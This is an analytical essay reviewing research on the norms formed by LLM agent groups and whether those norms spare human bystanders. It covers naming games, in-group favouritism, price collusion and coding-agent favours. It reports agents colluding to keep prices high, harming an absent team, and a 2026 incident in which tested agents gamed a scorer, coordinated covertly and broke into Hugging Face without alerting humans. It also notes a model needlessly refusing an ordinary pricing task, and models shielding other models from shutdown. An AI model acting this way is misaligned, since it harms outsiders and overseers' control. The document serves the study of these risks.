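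Telling humans from AIs would also take less effort per deal as agents made more deals, because one agent could identify a customer once and share the result with every copy of itself. It would become easier still if a law required AI agents to announce themselves, or if a registry let people prove they were human. Such measures could prevent a good deal of fraud, but they would also make it easier to have one rule for AIs and another for humans.

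It is harder to tell whose interests an agent, an account or a company represents. A person's AI assistant may negotiate much like any other AI, and pensioners and AIs may own shares in the same firm. Robbing that firm would hurt both, so even an AI that knew who owned the shares might be unable to rob only the humans.

A shared rule also protects humans only against harms that AIs want to avoid themselves. The delivery agents might adopt a rule against blocking anyone's way, but they don't sleep, so they have no reason to adopt one against noise at night.

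### What humans would have to bring

Fear among AIs can protect humans only if humans have enough power to change who would win, even if they couldn't win alone, and can use it in time. Humans have ample power now because they control the hardware, but only if they act together. If AIs with powers of 3 and 4 faced one with a power of 8, humans with a total power of 1.5 could save the weaker AIs. They could do so even if they were split into two groups of 0.75, but not if one group stayed neutral.

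A human bloc that bargains with AIs must be visible, so that allies know whom to approach and what it can contribute. If humans instead rely for protection on being hard to tell apart from AIs, they are safer without a registry, a uniform or a separate legal status.

If humans and weaker AIs jointly owned firms, such as ones that run data centers, their combined power might be enough to shift the balance of power, and a stronger AI would find it hard to rob one group without robbing the other. The humans' share would need to include some real control over the machines. Otherwise, their AI partners could remove them from the firm and keep all its power.

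## What norms do language-model agents form, and do they count humans?

Most of the theory comes from models of people, firms and animals. Since 2024, researchers have also put groups of LLM agents into simple games to see what rules they settle on. Few of these experiments include a bystander, but they give direct evidence on how such agents choose a convention, whom they favour and how easily a group's norms change.

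### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, two randomly paired agents each choose a name from a list, try to match each other's choice, and then move on to new partners. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model, that chose among ten letters of the alphabet. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents could see their last five encounters, but their instructions described a game with a single partner and never mentioned a group.

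The researchers tried Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the whole group ended up using one letter, and all but the oldest model did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds as groups of 24. Nobody rewarded agreement across the group, so it arose from pairs trying to match.

Each model's groups favoured some letters over others, even though every letter earned the same reward. This sometimes happened even when a single agent with no memory chose evenly, because the bias appears as agents build up memories. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 51% of the time in its first encounter, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and 56% in its third. The model responds differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a Q and then Q against an M next chose M 85% of the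 time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Once M is slightly more common, choosing it succeeds more often, so its lead grows.

Agents can therefore settle on a convention for reasons unrelated to anyone's payoff, including their own. We can't tell from this game whether that would still happen if the payoffs differed. But if the street and the depot were equally good for the delivery companies, the residents' peace could depend on how the agents' model happens to process a list of past meetings.

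Testing one agent won't reveal such a bias, and testing a small group can mislead too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models chose between two words for every possible memory, and used the records to simulate groups of up to thousands of agents. The models had nearly the same individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his". A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

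Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes and in every run at the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

In the delivery game, a large population could stay almost forever at whichever convention it started with. Here every agent starts with a blank memory, and chance events average out in a large group, so every run follows nearly the same path to the same convention. A developer could test small groups, find that a third of the runs settle on the convention that spares bystanders, and then release ten thousand agents that never adopt it.

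### How few agents can change a convention

A committed minority is a small share of agents that follow one behaviour whatever the others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues let groups of LLM agents settle on one of two letters, then introduced agents that always used the other. In earlier experiments with people, the tipping point, or the committed share needed to change the group's choice, was about 25%. For the LLM agents it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Llama 3.1 groups that started with their less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

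By comparison, agents in the delivery game that always chose their best reply would leave the street only once 59 out of 100 went to the depot. The LLM agents switched much more readily. After a failed first encounter, Llama 3.1 agents switched to their partner's letter 97% of the time, so one partner that kept its own letter could convert several agents in turn.

However, agents lose nothing by changing letters once the others follow, whereas moving to the depot permanently lowers each agent's payoff from 7 to 5. A minority that asks for such a sacrifice may therefore have to be larger. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

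### What makes agents take sides

All agents in the naming game belong to the same group, but Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, split agents into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and tested what makes them favour their own. The main experiments used societies of eight agents. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw some of what others gave. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions. Chen ran about 4,400 societies with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

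Favouritism here means the points an agent gives to the insider minus the points it gives to the outsider. Earlier studies had found that a group label was enough to produce a lot of favouritism, but the agents in them couldn't keep any points for themselves. Under that rule, the label alone made GPT-4.1 mini give insiders 6.2 points more than outsiders, but the gap fell to 1.8 when it could keep points. The gap shrank in all twelve OpenAI models where the label had produced a large one, with the median falling from about 6 points to about 2.

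Experience mattered more when giving had a cost. Ten rounds together increased favouritism by 3.8 points in GPT-4.1 mini, and by about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. Agents also extended this favouritism to strangers who had their group's label.

Chen replaced the ten rounds with invented records to find out what the agents were learning. The table shows the favouritism that followed in five of the models. A negative number means the outsider got more.

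| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

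Most agents did what they had seen their group do. When they saw their group favour the other side, they did too, and this held for all eighteen models. An individual's record could also outweigh group membership. Eleven of the OpenAI models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider, while the four smallest preferred the insider.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both copied favouritism when shown an invented record that contained it, although they had at first seemed immune. In the live rounds, Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Its live societies stayed fair because every member was a copy that opened with an even split, so there was no favouritism to imitate. Astra copied favouritism mainly from others. It stayed almost even when shown only its own biased choices, but favoured insiders by 5.0 when shown only other agents' choices. Such agents might therefore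 look reliably fair until they work with agents that favour insiders, and then start to do the same.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied its group's generosity to the other side but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in resistance to favouring its own side, which limits how far it conforms. This is the study's most encouraging result for outsiders, although each test used only eight societies.

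The group's opinion also affected whom agents punished. When a member cheated, in most models nearly all agents paid a point to disavow the cheating. When the rest of the group excused it, the share that paid fell to 44% in GPT-4.1, 42% in GPT-4o and 8% in o3. Agents might also stop punishing those who harm humans if the others excused them.

Good examples had to be repeated. Chen expected that a tournament winner who shared the prize would make agents more generous to the winner's whole group, but sharing improved only how they treated the winner. Many of the stronger models also treated newcomers badly, giving an established member about 9 points and a newcomer about 1. Humans who rarely deal with a group of agents could remain newcomers to it for a long time.

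These results depend partly on wording. The effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini disappeared when Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, but it persisted in the nine stronger models under all four wordings.

### When the other group is human

Chen's groups were arbitrary, and all their members were AI agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, looked at what happens when the other group is human. They had 64 agents running GPT-4o mini each divide points between two recipients by picking one of 13 options. Option 7 treated both recipients alike, and lower-numbered options favoured the agent's own group. In one version, option 1 gave the insider 18 points and the outsider 6, and option 7 gave them 12 each.

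The table shows the average option when one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider. The rows differ in how much the outsider typically lost for each point the insider gained.

| Outsider's loss per point gained | Other group were agents | Other group described as human | Described as human, but agents doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
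| 0.5 | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

Agents clearly favoured their own group over other agents, and the bias grew over the trials. When they believed the other group was human, they treated both recipients about equally throughout. The last column shows the strongest of several tests that made agents doubt the others were human. The bias returned, and in two of the three versions it was stronger than the bias against other agents. In a small test, a safeguard against such false beliefs made the choices neutral again.

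Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly that applies only when it believes it is dealing with a human. That would change some of the advice about identification. Humans are safer hiding their identity from AIs that want to cheat them, as in the fraud example in the previous section, but if AIs have learned to be considerate to humans, it is safer to be able to prove you are one. Someone who deals through an AI assistant may then lose that protection.

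The evidence for such a norm is still thin. It comes from one small model, whose agents gave up nothing by being fair. Chen's results suggest that labels have an exaggerated effect on agents when giving requires no sacrifice. Consideration for humans might also shrink once an agent has to give something up for it, but neither study tested that. Each agent's profile also described it as a pupil at a boarding school, so it is doubtful that "us" meant AIs rather than classmates.

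### What costs an agent its good name

Reputation could protect humans if agents gave worse ratings to those who treated humans badly. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person helps another or refuses to. Each model had to rate the potential helper as good or bad, given its own earlier opinion of the person in need.

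All but one of the models broadly agreed that helping people in good standing is good and refusing them is bad. Most also approved of helping people with a bad reputation, but they differed on whether refusing them was bad. In most model families, newer and larger models moved from image score, which counts any refusal as bad, towards simple standing, which would let agents refuse to help a human in bad standing.

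The researchers also simulated populations that used these rules. When everyone shared the same opinions, stern judging produced the most cooperation, scoring about 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for simple standing and 0.51 for image score. When opinions were private, a model whose judgements were close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to image score produced a moderate amount. A developer who wanted the most cooperation under shared reputations might therefore choose stern judging, which rewards agents for refusing to help a human with a bad reputation.

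Instructions can change the rule. When Pires and colleagues told four models to aim for as much cooperation as possible, all four moved towards image score. The ratings of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background that the characters' names suggested, and even more with the situation. All the characters were people, so the study didn't test whether an AI would lose its good reputation among other AIs by mistreating a human.

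### Are these really norms?

Agents that all use the letter M have a convention, but they may not think anyone ought to use it. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that similar behaviour can come from imitation, self-interest or a shared sense of what is right, and that only the last would be a norm in Bicchieri's sense. They had twelve agents play a game in which members of small groups contributed to a common pot. After each round, they privately asked every agent what others typically contributed and what was acceptable.

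Agents came to agree on what was typical and, less closely, on what was acceptable. Those that had given less than they considered acceptable tended to give more in the next round, which suggests that their view of what was acceptable had some influence. But the questions also changed the behaviour they were meant to explain. Contributions rose by between 0.6 and 1.4 points out of 10 in all four models when the researchers asked about expectations and let agents see their earlier answers.

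These agents' norms concerned only the agents themselves, as do those in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). In that study, agents harvest a shared resource, propose rules, vote on them and punish one another. The researchers judge a group by how long it survives and how close its harvest comes to the best sustainable level. If the resource were a fishery, a village downstream could go hungry without affecting either score.

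Another objection, from Barrie and Törnberg's *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), is that models recognize the naming game as a coordination game and reproduce conventions from their training data. The original researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that when several models were asked who they were playing against, they all answered that it was a single partner. The best plan against one partner is to stick with the first word that works. If every pair did that, the group would never agree, because different pairs start with different words. Recall of training data also can't easily explain why groups of different models favour different words, or why a minority can overturn an established word.

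The reply deals well with the claim that models are reciting a known result. The models may still draw on what they have read in each choice, but so will agents in real use. Chen adds that a model reciting the textbook theory of group bias wouldn't favour the other group after seeing its own group do so.

Agents' ability to recognize an experiment is a more serious problem if it makes them behave better than usual. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies of LLM societies, found that 91% broke at least one of six rules for a valid experiment. About half of the prompts steered agents towards a particular result. Given only the instructions, six recent models identified the experiment 65% of the time, and they were especially good at recognizing games about cooperation or bargaining. When the auditors repeated five experiments with better controls, the reported effects often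 vanished or reversed.

The audit is aimed at studies that use LLM agents to learn about people, so some of its rules matter less here. For example, an experiment about AI agents doesn't have to match human data. But a model told that "the other group are humans" may well infer that someone is testing how it treats them.

### Would regard for humans last?

Developers train models to be considerate to people. Agents that then spend months dealing mostly with one another might keep that habit or pick up the habits of their group.

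There is some reason to expect the majority's opinion to outweigh a model's own bias. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) separates the majority's influence on an agent's opinion from the model's own bias. In tests with three models and groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew as groups got larger, while the models' own bias tended to shrink.

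Suppose an agent keeps its trained view until the majority's pull is stronger than its own bias. If the bias has a strength of 0.5 and the pull is 1.5 times the majority's lead, the agent switches when two thirds of the group disagree with it. If the bias falls to 0.3 and the pull rises to 1.8 times the lead, it switches at 58%.

Conformity would at first help a considerate group stay considerate, because it has no hostile majority to copy. The risk arises when the group meets agents with other habits, or when harming humans starts to benefit the group. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would look equally fair among agents that were all fair, but Astra copied favouritism when other agents showed it and Opus mostly didn't. Testing a model only among well-behaved copies of itself would miss that difference.

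Regard for humans could also fade from one version of a model to the next. If a developer trained a new version on records of agents neglecting bystanders, the new version could learn to neglect them too, even if no agent had changed its behaviour while in use.

The delivery game could provide a better test. Experimenters would first measure the weight *w* that each agent gives a human bystander, using the simpler task from Bland and Nikiforakis's experiment, in which the agent chooses between the payoffs of the two matches without having to coordinate with anyone. An agent that spares the bystander when the street would leave her with −16, but not when it would leave her with −6, has a weight between 0.1 and 0.2. Agents should be able to exchange points for something they need, such as extra attempts at their task, so that they give something up when they spare her.

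Next, give copies of the agent a thousand rounds of different experience and measure *w* again.

| Experience between the measurements | What a fall in *w* would suggest |
|---|---|
| Working alone, with an equally long record | Long tasks weaken the training by themselves |
| Dealing with agents that spare her, with no gain from harming her | Dealing with other agents weakens it |
| Dealing with similar agents that could all earn more by harming her | Temptation weakens it |
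| Dealing with a group in which one in ten always harms her | A few bad examples weaken it |

The researchers should repeat this with groups ranging from eight agents to several hundred, since results from small groups can be misleading. The bystander should be certainly human in some runs, only probably human in others, and another AI in the rest. The researchers should also vary the wording, hide the choices inside ordinary scheduling work, and then ask separate copies of the agents whether they can tell it's a test.

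If *w* did not fall among several hundred agents, some of them hostile, even when the agents knew only that the bystander was probably human, that would be good evidence that trained regard for bystanders can last. If it fell only in the groups with bad examples, developers would need to focus more on which agents theirs interact with than on how long theirs run.

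## Do AI agents that cooperate harm third parties in practice?

Pricing is the best-studied case of agents that gain by cooperating at someone else's expense. If two sellers keep their prices high, both earn more and their customers pay more. The customers can buy less, but they can't make either seller undercut the other.

### How pricing programs keep prices high

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated a market in which programs set prices by Q-learning. Such a program keeps a running estimate of how much each price earns in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. Nobody told the programs to collude, yet they learned to charge more than sellers would if they competed. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, then gradually raised it again over several rounds.

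*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) later used much the same market, in which a short punishment can be enough to deter a price cut. Each unit costs 1 to make. Two competing sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 each per round, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 in that round, a gain of 7.2. But if the other responds and both then spend just one round at the competitive price, the first seller earns 11.5 less in that round than it would have at 1.92, so the cut leaves it worse off.

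Customers lose more than the sellers gain when both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.92. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, falls by about 39 a round, while the two sellers together gain 23.

Q-learning programs need long training, and competitors can exploit them, so it was unclear how much their apparent collusion mattered outside simulations. *Institutional AI* (2026) also mentions evidence that some of this apparent collusion may have occurred only because the programs explored too few alternatives.

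### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with GPT-4, which needs no extra training. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. Their instructions made the seller's long-run profit the top priority. The instructions didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also an AI, and the agents couldn't exchange messages.

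In half of the 42 runs, the instructions also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". These agents earned close to the monopoly profit, and some charged more than a monopolist would. In the other half, the instructions pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Those agents charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Customers therefore paid noticeably more or less depending on a sentence that most sellers would consider harmless. In a February 2026 repeat of the runs with the profitability warning, this time using GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79.

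The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Few sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of the 239 that did were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised the agent's price by an average of about 5% of the monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much. Fear of a price war therefore contributed to the high prices, but the effect was too small to explain most of the markup.

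The researchers told the agents to maximize profit, so it is not surprising that customers' losses didn't restrain them. In the terms of the delivery game, the instructions gave customers a weight of zero, so any concern for them had to come from the model's training. These experiments don't show whether agents would overcharge people if nobody had asked them to make money.

But real sellers do ask for that. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. The agents reached high prices without discussing them, which is surprising because each could have pursued profit by undercutting the other. Honest sellers could therefore overcharge their customers without intending to. They might not find this out by asking the AI, since ChatGPT said it wouldn't lead the researchers to collude when they asked.

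Agents that can communicate may collude more. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that agents can collude when incentives or channels allow it. This does not show how often they would do so in ordinary business.

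### What brings prices down

Telling agents not to collude can lower prices sharply. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents running DeepSeek-R1 raised prices by 22%, and two running a newer closed-source model raised them by 57%. But when the experimenters told two patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price was 1.04, which the study lists as a 29% reduction. These percentages fit a competitive price of 1.47, as in the market above. If production also cost 1 per unit, the agents were selling almost at cost, and few sellers would choose an instruction that left them so little profit.

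The evidence is mixed on whether impatient agents charge less. The folk theorem suggests that impatient sellers find it harder to keep prices high, and short-sighted agents in the same study did charge much less. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price hardly changed, and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to include worries about price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future made the agents think about it more.

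In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), the customers were AI agents too. Sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and buyers at $100, so any price in between left both better off, but every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer. Oversight by a regulator made sellers less likely to collude, but using different models for different sellers didn't reliably do so. A freelancer who switches platforms may therefore get little relief, even if the two platforms use different models.

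Using an AI agent to shop may not protect consumers either. *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. This left consumers worse off, even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement with each other.

### Is anybody enforcing the high prices?

Customers see the same high prices whether sellers punish price cuts or misjudge the market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that only punishing price cuts is collusion. A cartel needs each seller to be ready to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts that make it unprofitable, and high prices alone don't show whether the sellers would do this.

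Fish and colleagues found fairly weak evidence that agents punish price cuts. In the runs with the higher prices, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its competitor had cut in the previous round, compared with about 0.02 in the other runs. At the higher rate, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would provoke a cut of less than 0.03 in the next round, far too little to take away its gain of 7.2. However, these rates are averages and may hide sharper responses to large cuts. An agent may also keep its price high because it expects a price war, even if its competitor would never start one.

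Some of the prices also look like mistakes. A price above the monopoly level hurts the seller as well as the customer. If both GPT-5.2 agents had always charged their average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5 a round, but they earned 27.2. Their prices must have been quite uneven, which one wouldn't expect from a well-run cartel.

The right remedy depends on why agents keep prices high. Better information might be enough to lower prices that agents keep high by mistake, but if agents keep them high by punishing anyone who undercuts, it could make the punishment more accurate.

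Collusion can also outlast the incentive that started it. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had begun to collude for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the experimenters told them it had. When one agent was replaced, the other kept colluding. While the reward was still available, the remaining agent also drew newcomers into collusion, including those that ran on other models. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but it often continued when they kept part of their memory.

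This behaviour is more like following a convention than weighing the reward. It also suggests that removing only the agent caught breaking the rules may achieve little, because its partners still remember how they worked together. Developers can at least erase those memories, which is impossible with the members of a human cartel.

### Favours at another team's expense

Agents can also harm bystanders when nobody has told them to make money and they gain nothing by cooperating. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied pairs of coding agents that shared a set of files. When one agent, Alice, needs a change to a file that belongs to the other, Bob, she is supposed to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that are safe for everyone. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable. Bob can still edit his file as a favour to Alice, although the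 instructions say that such changes should go through the reviewer. He earns nothing for the favour, and Alice never gets a chance to return it.

Some tasks contained a trap, where the obvious change would break an absent team's service but a safe alternative existed. The researchers ran the main test with four models. In half of the runs, the warm-up tasks also contained traps, so the agents had already dealt with a risky request while the reviewer was available.

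| Model | Tasks with a favour, safe warm-up | Favours on trap tasks that did harm, safe warm-up | Favours on trap tasks that did harm, warm-up with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0% | 1% |

Overall, 44% of the favours on trap tasks harmed the absent team. By default, the agents got no information about this harm, so most of it probably came from failing to check. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a safe way to help almost every time, so an agent that looked for one could evidently find it. Agents rarely refused outright. When they didn't do a favour, they usually did nothing or endorsed the change without making it.

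Favours were even more common in a second test with real software projects, where at least one occurred in 95% of runs. The researchers didn't measure harm to outsiders there.

They then tried several ways to reduce favours or make them safer, using only the GPT model. The last three rows come from runs in which every task was a trap.

| Measure | Tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that did harm |
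|---|---|---|
| Tell agents to send requests only to the reviewer | 86% → 61% | 45% → 44% |
| Tell agents to do only their own task | 86% → 0% | no favours |
| Remove the shared message channel | 86% → 20% | 45% → 33% |
| Penalize harm to the absent team | 78% → 71% | 44% → 24% |
| After a failure, list the files edited | 78% → 83% | 44% → 26% |
| After a failure, identify the change that caused it | 78% → 87% | 44% → 21% |

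The rule about requests failed because it applied to the wrong agent. Alice stopped asking Bob, but Bob could still see her requests to the reviewer and fulfilled them unprompted. Fewer favours meant less harm overall, but each favour was as risky as before. Telling agents to do only their own task ended the favours, but it also left Alice unable to finish her work while the reviewer was away.

With neither the penalty nor the more precise feedback, 34% of the trap tasks ended in harm to the absent team. The penalty reduced this to 17% and the feedback to 18%, but Alice finished 84% of her tasks with the feedback and only 71% with the penalty. Many agents apparently lacked information about whom they were hurting more than they lacked a reason to avoid it. However, the feedback arrives only after somebody has suffered a failure.

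The agents also helped less when helping used up something they needed. Bob normally had 15 turns for each task and did favours in 86% of tasks. With eight turns, he did favours in 43%, and with four he did none, although he still finished nearly all his own work. When the researchers told him to help if possible, he did favours in 87% of tasks even with four turns. How often Bob helped was therefore easy to change, but none of these instructions told him to help the absent team.

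### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and why, based on about 1,300 records of their work and reasoning.

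OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity benchmark that required each to break into a test program by exploiting a specified weakness. Its creators estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to get the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, but OpenAI ran no such check.

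This case is more serious than the pricing experiments because it involved a real company and the agents knew they were exceeding their task. But it is a single incident with an unusual setup. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

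METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so its account may be too favourable to them.

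### A norm, a shared incentive or imitation?

A shared incentive explains much of the attack. METR had its AI analysts classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 of them showed interest in the scorer. Hundreds of agents that run on the same model and face the same problem can reach the same conclusion without influencing one another.

Imitation played a part too. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack before one showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and over 90% eventually joined. The breakthrough gave each agent a better reason to join, so the rise doesn't prove that they copied one another. But some agents gave the others' behaviour as a reason. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the experiments in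 which agents treated outsiders the way they had seen their group treat them.

The agents also had something close to norms, mostly about how they treated one another. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work. One agent wanted to take over a job from another agent that had gone silent. It looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and went ahead only when nobody objected. The agent it replaced later thanked it. Other agents ignored holds, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto.

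Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could learn from the result. Other agents pressured the volunteers, urging one to honour a commitment because the information would save hundreds. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already failed. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their loyalty. In 2026, researchers at Berkeley likewise found that AI models will protect other models from shutdown.

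The attack therefore seems to have resulted mainly from a shared incentive, which imitation and group loyalty then strengthened. There is little sign that the agents thought they ought to attack outsiders. Their norms did almost nothing to protect Hugging Face and made a large group better at pursuing what its members already wanted.

### Agents that held back

A few agents did try to protect outsiders. METR describes one that recognized the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another stayed in the attack but avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent obeyed. The fourth agent had itself done much to make the attack possible, so it evidently objected to deceiving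 a person but not to breaking into a company.

The veto shows that a group of agents can enforce a rule to protect an outsider, even during an attack. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

METR's records may leave out many agents that behaved better. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied only those that used the message board. Many of the others may have had tasks they could solve or never found the board, so their absence isn't evidence that they would have refused.

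Refusals in the other experiments are also hard to interpret. When Fish and colleagues tested Claude 2.1 as a seller, it abandoned two of three runs, and in one refusal it objected that its advice might help manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. But it had no competitor in that test, so it was refusing an ordinary pricing task. Claude Sonnet 5.5's treatment of the absent team is more useful evidence, because it almost never harmed that team and still helped its partner.

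No agent in METR's records alerted a human, and METR's search found only between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Developers could remove one of these obstacles by giving every agent an easy way to reach a person. They would also have to train agents to use it when the wrongdoers are their colleagues.
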